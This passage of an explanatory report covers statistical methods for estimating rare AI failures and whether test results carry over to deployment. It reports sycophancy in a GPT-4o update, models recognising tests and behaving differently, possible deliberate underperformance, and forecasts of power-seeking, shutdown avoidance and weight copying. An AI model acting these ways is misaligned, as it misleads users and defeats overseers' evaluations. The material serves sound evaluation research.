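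This takes surprisingly few tests, because each test sets all 20 factors and so covers 1,140 three-way settings at once. A test with random settings misses a particular three-way setting with probability 7/8. After N random tests, the expected number still missing is

9,120 × (7/8)^N

which falls below 1 when N reaches 69. Some set of 69 tests must therefore cover all 9,120, and software that designs such sets can do it with fewer, roughly 20 to 30.

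The 20 factors have 2^20, or 1,048,576, full combinations, and the 69 tests cover about 0.007% of them. The vendor could truthfully report either that figure or 100% coverage for the same tests. Which figure is more relevant depends on how many factors must coincide to cause a failure.

| Factors that must coincide | Chance that 69 random tests include the combination |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 99% |
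| 6 | 66% |
| 8 | 24% |
| 10 | 7% |

For conventional software, there is some reason to expect that failures depend on only a few factors. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied failure reports from several kinds of software and concluded that combinations of about four to six factors were enough to explain the failures. This may not hold for a language model, which can respond to any detail of a long conversation, including details that are hard to express as a yes/no factor. Testing the combination that causes a failure may also not be enough to reveal it. If the agent fails on that combination one time in ten, a single test will miss the failure 90% of the time.

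### Driving scenarios

Developers of driverless cars rely heavily on scenarios because they can't drive enough miles before release to show that the cars are safe, as Kalra and Paddock calculated. A scenario might be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, with a range of possible speeds, distances and light levels. Each test uses one value from each range, such as 30 miles an hour, 20 metres and dusk. Coverage is the share of listed scenarios, or of bands within those ranges, that the tests have included.

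*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenario-based testing gives developers no statistical basis for deciding when to stop. Nobody can test every combination of values, so developers usually divide the values into bands and set a coverage target. The bands are arbitrary, and a developer who divides speeds into bands of 10 miles an hour will reach 100% sooner than one who uses bands of 5. More seriously, even full coverage leaves the car's remaining failure rate unknown, because coverage measures which situations the developer tested, not how often they occur on the road.

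If a developer lists 100 kinds of scenario and the car passes 100 tests of each, coverage is 100% after 10,000 tests. One kind, following another car in traffic, makes up 20% of the situations the car meets on the road. By the rule of three, 100 passed tests leave a failure rate of up to 3% for that kind, so up to 0.6% overall. If the car had instead passed 10,000 tests drawn at random from real driving, the bound would be 0.03%, 20 times lower. Even the 0.6% bound holds only if the list is complete and the tests of each kind are typical of that kind.

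Zhao and colleagues propose to estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rate for each kind of scenario by its share of real driving, then adding the results. A developer could then choose an acceptable failure rate in advance and stop testing when the evidence indicates that the car's rate is below it. This requires good data on how often each kind of scenario occurs, and those frequencies change as cities build and dig up roads. Developers also tend to pick unusually hard cases within each kind, and would have to correct for that.

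People often defend scenario testing as a better way to find faults, even if it can't measure risk. Zhao and colleagues show that whether it is better depends on where the fault is. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes a failure in one of every 10,000 situations on the road, always in the same kind of scenario. The developer again divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 kinds.

| Share of driving made up by the affected kind | Chance that scenario tests miss the fault | Chance that random driving situations miss it |
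|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 20% | 95% | 37% |

Scenario tests almost always find a fault that affects a rare kind of scenario, because they include that kind far more often than it occurs in traffic, but they include common kinds too seldom. The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress, because removing many faults like those in the IBM systems, which each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation, would improve a car's safety less than removing one that causes a failure every week.

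### Topics, skills and categories of risk

For language models, the list usually consists of topics, skills or kinds of harm, and how people compile it affects which failures it covers. To build a Google benchmark of questions that are easy for people, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026, *Humanity's First Exam*) collected widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models, expanded these into 500 trial questions, and sorted the questions into 23 skills. Such a list is much more likely to include an obviously absurd mistake than a plausible but wrong answer about tax, which the user may never notice.

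The finished benchmark has questions for 20 of the 23 skills, which is 87% coverage. The covered skills include "constraint satisfaction" (which includes following strict formatting instructions), with 52 questions, and causal reasoning, with only eight, in two groups of four variants. Even if those eight were independent, a model that answered them all correctly could still fail up to 31% of such questions, at 95% confidence.

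A developer can measure how often a list of prepared responses falls short. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that deal with people in everyday situations, uses a simulated resident who reacts to what the robot does. The simulation draws on a set of reactions written in advance, and when none of them fits, it generates a new one or stays silent. In runs with two leading models, the written reactions were sufficient 84% of the time, while the simulation generated a new one 10% of the time and stayed silent the other 6%. The gap made little difference to the scores, since generated reactions changed the result in only 6 of 1,500 episodes.

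The vendor of the customer-service agent could do something similar by sorting 1,000 real conversations into its test categories and reporting how many fit none of them. Outsiders can also help extend a list. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### Repeats and close variants

Even with a complete list, a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five gave at least one correct answer in every family, so they could usually do the task but did not do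 it reliably.

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions right about 89% of the time. The failures were also unevenly spread: visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which a buyer would not learn from an overall score. (These are not failure rates for ordinary use. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries.)

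The drop is larger on professional tasks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave AI agents 17 programming tasks in engineering simulation. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% when one success in three tries was enough, and 77.1% when all three had to succeed. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) repeated each of its accounting tasks eight times:

| Model | Success on a single run | Success on all eight runs |
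|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look equally good on one run, but only Gemini has tasks that it passed every time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of the tasks at least once, but it had mixed results on about 43% of all tasks. With one run per task, chance would decide whether each task in that 43% counted as a pass or a failure, even though task coverage would be 100%.

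### Estimating what the tests have not yet found

The measures above all need a list written in advance. The Good–Turing estimate instead uses the failures that testers have already found to estimate how often new types will appear. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure is approximately

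(number of failure types seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

If five failure types each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test will reveal a new type is about 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If we set aside one of the 10,000 tests at random, it would show a failure type absent from the other 9,999 only if it was one of the five tests that produced those types. The next test is in almost the same position, except that we compare it with 10,000 tests instead of 9,999.

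If 0.05% of conversations contain a failure of a type that never appeared in testing, a system that handles a million conversations a day will have about 500 such failures a day. These could all be of the same type, or of as many as 500 different types.

The estimate can separate vendors with identical failure rates. Suppose vendors A and B each find 20 failures in 10,000 tests. Vendor A's failures are of two types, which appeared ten times each, while vendor B's are of 20 types, which appeared once each. Both vendors then fix every type they found, without introducing new faults. The estimated failure rate that remains is close to zero for vendor A, but about 0.2% for vendor B, the same as before the repairs. (By the rule of three, vendor A's rate could still be up to about 0.03%.)

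Like the rule of three, the method assumes independent tests drawn from the operational profile, a grader that catches every failure and a system that doesn't change. If the vendor generated 100 versions of each template, a rare failure type may show up many times because its template did, and the estimate will be too low. The grader also has to sort failures into types consistently. If the vendor files all five failures that were the only ones of their type under "wrong refund", no type has appeared exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. An estimate based on a count as small as five is also imprecise, and the true chance could easily be twice the estimate. Finally, the method estimates only how often unseen failure types occur, not how much harm they do.

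Within those limits, it provides a stopping rule that coverage lacks, which is to continue testing until the chance of finding a new type is acceptably low. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Böhme, 2018) proposes this kind of reasoning for automated software testing, treating program behaviours as a biologist would treat species in a rainforest.

### Using coverage to find gaps

Coverage is useful because low coverage identifies areas the tests have missed. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended it for that purpose in 2014, and objected only to using it as a quality target. Aviation engineers also write tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find code that no test reached. Each gap means that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

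The customer-service vendor could learn a lot from the same exercise. If it checks its 10,000 tests against a list of languages and finds none in Spanish, it knows without any statistics that it has no direct evidence about Spanish-speaking shoppers. The vendor needs such checks even if it samples randomly, because a rare situation, such as a shopper who mentions wanting to harm themselves, may not appear in the sample, whereas the vendor can test a situation on its list a thousand times.

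Coverage becomes less useful once a vendor has promised to reach 100%, because the quickest way to reach that figure is to write one easy test for each remaining item. So buyers should ask for the full list of items, with the number of tests and failures for each.

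## Can rare failures be estimated from a small set of tests?

Rare failures can sometimes be estimated from a small set of tests, though usually only to within a factor of ten or so. If a system passes 1,000 tests, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That calculation uses only whether the system passed each test. But an agent that handles a message properly once may still fail on it the next time, and the chance of failure varies enormously between messages. If the customer-service agent passed two tests, it may have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing an address in the first and a one-in-a-trillion chance in the second.

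Researchers use this extra information in two main ways. In *extrapolation*, they measure how quickly the chance of failure rises among the worst messages tested, and project the trend to a larger number of messages. They usually do this to estimate how dangerous the worst of a million shoppers' messages will be. In *importance sampling*, they make failures more common in the test, then adjust the count to correct for that. They usually do this to estimate how often the agent will fail on one particular message.

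### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Suppose the vendor writes 1,000 messages that ask for another customer's address, and the agent refuses every time. To forecast what happens with more messages, Jones and colleagues start by measuring p, the chance that a given query produces a bad output. They pick one specific bad output and multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to each of its words in turn. This takes a single pass through the model and works even for tiny probabilities. Sending the query many times and counting the bad outputs would take much more compute and couldn't measure such small probabilities. However, their method leaves out other wordings of the same harmful answer.

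The next step converts each p to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

| Chance of a bad output | Score |
|---|---|
| One in a million | −2.63 |
| 1% | −1.53 |
| 25% | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A higher score means a more dangerous query. The score has no upper limit, so a projection can't produce a probability above 100%.

Now let S(τ) be the share of queries that score above τ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many kinds of data the logarithm of this share falls in a roughly straight line at the top end:

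log S(τ) = aτ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that only one query in n exceeds, so they set S(τ) to 1/n and solve for τ:

−log n = aτ + b

τ = −(log n + b)/a

(Their paper prints a minus sign before b, but the algebra gives a plus.)

Suppose the vendor's fitted slope is −3, and the worst of its 1,000 messages lies on the line and has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an address. That message's score is −2.626 and log(1/1,000) is −6.908, so b is −14.785. For a million messages, log n is 13.816, and the forecast score is −(13.816 − 14.785)/(−3), or −0.323. Converting back gives p = exp(−exp(0.323)), so the worst of a million messages is forecast to have about a 25% chance of producing an address.

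| Number of messages | Forecast chance of disclosure for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 1 million | 25% |

The 25% applies only to the worst message. Anyone who finds that message would need about four tries on average to get an address.

The forecast is sensitive to the slope. It would be 65% with a slope of −2 and 9% with a slope of −4. Errors of that size are common when only ten points determine the line.

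### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models that Anthropic released in 2024. For each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological, they had a model write 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions for making it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

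Those tests used the shortcut of a single fixed output. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 queries 100 or 500 times and counted the answers that contained a key term. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But these chances were large enough to measure directly from the samples, so they were much larger than many of those in the main test and probably easier to forecast.

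Jones and colleagues also forecast three kinds of misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in cases where no prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, and developers would most need the forecast in those cases. A model may also act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

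Risk also adds up across queries that are each unlikely to cause harm. If a million messages each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disclosure, there is a 63% chance of at least one disclosure. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. They forecast it for up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of about a factor of 20 when they used 1,000 test queries.

None of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered more than a thousandfold increase in scale. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries a day is a millionfold increase, and any error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast as the scale increases. They also drew the test queries and later queries from the same source, and didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

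### Why forecasts usually run high, and when they run low

Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, especially for longer extrapolations. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain this by splitting the forecast error into parts.

One part comes from fitting a line to a few random points. Schwarzer and Niekum show that on average this raises the forecast for nearly every combination of sample size and forecast distance that a developer would choose. Part of the reason is that least squares, the usual way to fit a line, treats the test scores as exact even though chance affects them, which tends to make the line too flat. If the true slope in the vendor's example were −3 and the fitted slope −2.5, the forecast for a million messages would be 42% instead of 25%, which is a safer error than a forecast that is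 too low.

The forecast's accuracy also depends on whether the scores follow a straight line. The forecast is too high if very high scores are rarer than the line implies, and too low if they are more common. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several measures on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that the shape varied widely with the measure and the sample size, so a developer can't apply one standard correction.

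The most dangerous error occurs when the tests miss a rare kind of input that carries a high risk. Suppose one shopper in 50,000 pastes a forwarded email thread into the chat, and the agent discloses an address in half of these conversations. A representative set of 1,000 messages has a 98% chance of containing no such thread, in which case the line is fitted only to other kinds of messages. For 100,000 messages, the line predicts a worst-case chance of disclosure of 5%. But on average two of those messages will contain a thread, and each of the two has a 50% chance of leading the agent to disclose an address.

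The vendor could not tell from the ten fitted scores that the test had missed a kind of message. It could estimate how often unseen kinds turn up by applying the Good–Turing estimate to kinds of message instead of kinds of failure, but this would not show how risky they are. Drawing test messages from real use, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations, makes the sample more realistic but doesn't guarantee that it includes every rare kind.

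Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model further so that its failures become easier to forecast. In their first experiment, they gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and told it never to reveal it. Most of the prompts used ordinary tricks to get the password, but a few contained text that a program had optimised to extract it. The researchers set the proportions so that these stronger attacks would usually appear in the larger sample but not in the small test sample. In one illustrative case, the worst prompt was forecast to have a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the true figure was 93%.

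After training, the squared forecast error on new passwords was about 60 times smaller, or 75 times smaller with a final statistical correction, so the typical error fell about eightfold. Training the model directly against leaks, applying the statistical correction alone, and combining the two each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 20.

A model can also become more predictable by failing more often, as in the illustrative case, where the forecast and the true chance of failure both rose to about 98%. In the main experiments, the researchers blocked training changes that would raise the risk, and the chance of a leak from the worst prompt fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

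The second experiment used a program that crosses an eight-by-eight grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The test sample had roughly an 86% chance of containing none of these layouts, while the larger set had a 95% chance of containing at least one. The new training cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training (15-fold). With the statistical correction added, the new training cut the error 52-fold and ordinary training cut it 26-fold.

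These are small, artificial tests. In both, the training data included the rare, dangerous kind of input, so the developer had to know about it already. Developers therefore can't rely on the method for a danger nobody has thought of.

### Making failures more common, then correcting

Importance sampling starts with a single message. Suppose the agent answers a particular message with somebody's address once in 100,000 times, so that 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show nothing. The vendor alters a copy of the model so that it discloses the address one time in ten, which is 10,000 times as often. In 1,000 runs, the altered copy produces about 100 disclosures. The vendor counts each as one ten-thousandth of a disclosure, and the estimate is

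100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

In practice, the correction differs from one reply to the next. With k replies from the altered copy, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if reply x is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write that exact reply, and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy would. The vendor can calculate p(x) without seeing the original model write x.

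Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied this to harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They first gave 313 requests to five small safety-trained models and compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly drawn ones.

| Model | Requests whose most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
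| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then built a less safe version of each model and used it for importance sampling. This gave the same estimates as ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, though they tested it on only 20 leading questions for each.

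Small changes in wording changed the estimates a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

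Angell and colleagues dealt with this by combining the two strategies. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk of 30% of the reworded requests, then accurately predicted the risk of the worst of the remaining 70%. The test was fairly easy because a random split can put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, in which a failure with a rate of one in 10,000 would appear only about once, so their much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, are unconfirmed. They also tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason step by step before answering, whereas many current systems reason first and work through long tasks.

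### Failures that the altered copy misses

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious weakness of importance sampling. Suppose the agent can disclose an address in two ways, by writing it out or by sending a link to another customer's order, and each happens five times in a million. The altered copy writes out addresses 10% of the time but sends the wrong link no more often than the original does.

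A run of 1,000 replies will contain about 100 written addresses and almost certainly no wrong links. The estimate will then be five in a million, half the true rate, and will look stable. A wrong link will appear in about one run in 200. That link will count as a full failure, because the altered copy is no likelier than the original to send it, and the estimate will rise to about 100 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low. If wrong links made up 99% of disclosures, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low.

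Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by training the altered copy to fail more often while penalising it for differing too much from the original. They tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word. This made the true probability easy to find, because at each step of an ordinary run the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, including words that don't appear in the output.

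For single words with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling would take, including the computing used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2 were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For common events, the method needed more computing than ordinary sampling, about 60 times as much when the event was three common words in a given order, which happened about once in 390 runs. For a similar event with a probability of about one in 800,000, it needed 1/35 as much computing as ordinary sampling.

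A comparison by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, supports the same conclusion. They tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. For three kinds of harmful request, with true failure rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the method had errors of 31%, 44% and 129%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of samples would typically have errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%, so the failures were probably too common for importance sampling to help.

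Liu and colleagues propose an alternative method that needs no altered copy. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem closest to failure and drop some of the others. It adjusts how much each answer counts to keep the estimate correct on average. On a failure with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best versions did only as well as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples.

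The rival method is much more accurate than importance sampling if the definition of a failure changes after sampling. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition and reused the old samples, the importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low, while the best versions of their own method were within about 2%. If the vendor later decides that a postcode alone counts as a disclosed address, it should build a new altered copy and repeat the importance sampling.

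### Searching step by step

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a different approach, borrowed from physics. The researchers studied a tiny model that writes children's stories, and counted very hard-to-read text as a failure. Their program takes a story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The program is more likely to keep the new version if it is harder to read. After many steps, it reaches stories that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The researchers ran the search with different strengths of preference for hard-to-read text, then combined the results to recover the original model's probabilities.

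According to the conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts were enough to study stories with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. Unlike a forecast, the method also produces examples of the failures. The hardest stories were highly repetitive, and one repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. A developer could use such a pattern to build a simple filter.

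The estimates for the rarest events are rough. Doubling the length of the search changed some of them by nearly their full value, and nobody can check them against ordinary sampling. Most of the work used a single opening sentence. The search can run on the model's outputs alone, but it needs a score that rises gradually as the text approaches failure. Readability provides such a score. Disclosing an address usually doesn't, because an agent either discloses it or doesn't. Yang and colleagues tried the search on their word events, with slightly more computing than their own method used, and it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

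*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also uses intermediate stages, for models whose internals the tester can't see. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. If a failure has six stages of increasing severity, and one reply in ten reaches the first stage and one in ten of those at each stage reaches the next, the chance of the full failure is one in a million. The tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten, but does have to find a sensible series of stages.

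### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe variant in different proportions, measure how often each blend fails, and extrapolate the trend to the original model. Suppose a blend that is 60% original fails 10% of the time, and one that is 80% original fails 1% of the time. If the failure rate keeps falling tenfold with each 20-point increase, the original fails 0.1% of the time.

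Researchers tested a method for predicting rare failures on Qwen 3 4B, using 200 harmful requests. Among the requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, they tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method separated those requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many attempts, and better than importance sampling did.

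That gain is for ranking requests by risk. A method can rank them correctly while putting every failure rate ten times too low, so the result doesn't show that the method estimates the rates 30 times more efficiently. Pernice and Aranguri also observed the straight-line trend in only one small model. If safety training made failures drop sharply just before the blend reached the original, the estimate would be too high, and if the decline levelled off, it would be too low.

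### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation across queries (Jones and colleagues) | The chance of failure for each test query, even when very small | Real queries resemble the tests, and the highest scores follow a straight line | A rare, high-risk kind of query that the tests left out |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | An altered copy that fails more often, and word probabilities from both models | The copy fails in all the important ways the original does | Ways of failing that the copy rarely shows |
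| Step-by-step search (Dorman and colleagues) | Many outputs, and a score that rises towards failure | The search runs long enough to settle | Failures with no gradual path to them |
| Blending with a less safe model (Pernice and Aranguri) | A less safe variant that can be mixed with the original | The trend across blends continues to the original | A sudden change close to the original |

Only the first method directly accounts for the variety of messages users send. The other three normally estimate the failure rate for one query at a time, so a vendor would have to repeat them on a representative set of queries and combine the results, as Angell and colleagues did.

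The choice of estimation method also depends on whether an underestimate or an overestimate would do more harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way to score these methods. The scoring can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and it still gives a usable score when a method returns an estimate of zero. In tests on small models, the ranking changed with the penalty, and methods that tend to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalised more. A vendor deciding whether to release an agent that handles home addresses would have good reason to prefer those methods.

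All of these methods depend on the grader or on a stand-in such as a key word. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about 100 to 1. The estimate will also omit wrong links if the grader doesn't count them as disclosures, however the replies are sampled.

A buyer can ask the vendor to try its method on a more common failure first. If the agent gives a wrong delivery date once in 1,000 conversations, 100,000 ordinary runs will contain about 100 examples, enough to check an estimate made from 500 samples. A close match would make the vendor's estimate for disclosed addresses more credible but wouldn't confirm it, because the two failures may have unrelated causes.

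## Do results in tests carry over to real use?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with real users, but it turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too agreeable. They flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

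OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had gone through.

| Check | What it measured | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm done by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | A user whom the model flatters isn't malicious |
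| Hands-on use by experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some experts said it felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to look for |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and usage patterns | Users often like a model that agrees with them |

The trial is the most instructive of these because its conversations came from real use, which avoided the usual problems with invented test questions. Its weakness was that OpenAI judged the update largely by whether users liked it, and a user who enjoys a flattering answer won't report it as a failure.

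For this update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial therefore favoured behaviour that training had already encouraged. A trial ten times as large would probably have given the same wrong answer with narrower error bars. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in a post on its user forum (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short trial is poorly suited to detecting such changes.

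OpenAI released a model because its measurements looked good, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. The company now says this was the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

A company can close a gap like this once it knows what to measure. It is harder to deal with a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test.

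### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The clues are often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a customer whose order number is 12345. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models often judged that they were in a test even when their instructions described a real deployment. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the probability of that judgement by 13% to 27%, whatever the instructions said.

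What a model writes is a poor guide to what it has recognised. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six models whose internals are public. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two. They then checked whether the same difference separated real chat messages from benchmark questions. In every model, at the best layer, it ranked a random pair of one message and one question correctly more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 benchmark questions, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show any. (Benchmark questions differ from chat messages in style as well as purpose,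 so the signal may partly reflect style.)

Newer models may also recognise tests more while mentioning them less. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of test settings and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases where the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A company that relied on searching test transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

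### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model treats its situation as a test while keeping the task the same. Researchers do this by *steering*, which means finding the internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use and strengthening or weakening it while the model writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem did this in 2025, safety-relevant behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models.

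*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another experiment from 2025, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then used steering to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. The researchers created this difference deliberately, so their result is weak evidence of how common such differences are. It suggests that a developer with access to a model's internals could sometimes remove such a difference.

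However, Knecht and colleagues (2026) edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, and found at most small effects on the answers. I think the two sets of results are compatible.

Heidari and colleagues found only a weak link between what models recognise and what they write, so a model may still recognise a test after its remark about being tested is deleted. Together, the experiments show that recognising a test can change behaviour, but they don't provide a figure that a vendor could apply to its own model.

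This uncertainty has already affected real assessments. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. In an October 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that newer Claude models misbehaved less than Mythos 5 across 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. But the newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

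Awareness of being tested can also make a model do worse. A model that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful, and that belief can be wrong. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also deliberately underperform in tests of ability.

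A short calculation shows how much this could matter for a run of clean tests. Suppose the customer-service agent recognises a share a of the tests, and in those tests it fails k times as often as it would with a real shopper. If its real failure rate is p, its failure rate in testing is

p × (1 − a + a × k)

If the agent recognises 99% of the tests and fails a tenth as often in those, the factor in brackets is 0.109, and the 95% bound from 10,000 clean tests rises from 0.03% to about 0.28%. The vendor can get a rough estimate of a by asking the model to classify the tests, but it can't estimate k from the tests alone. If the agent recognised every test and never failed when it did, 10,000 clean tests would provide no evidence about how often it fails with real shoppers.

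### Replaying real conversations

A company with an existing product can avoid many of these clues by building its tests out of real conversations. OpenAI calls its version of this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
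2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The vendor of the customer-service agent could do the same before switching models in May. It could sample, say, 100,000 of April's conversations, cut each one off after a shopper's message, and have the new model answer. The sample would contain misspelt questions, angry shoppers and half-finished sentences in about the same proportions as real use, without testers having to invent them.

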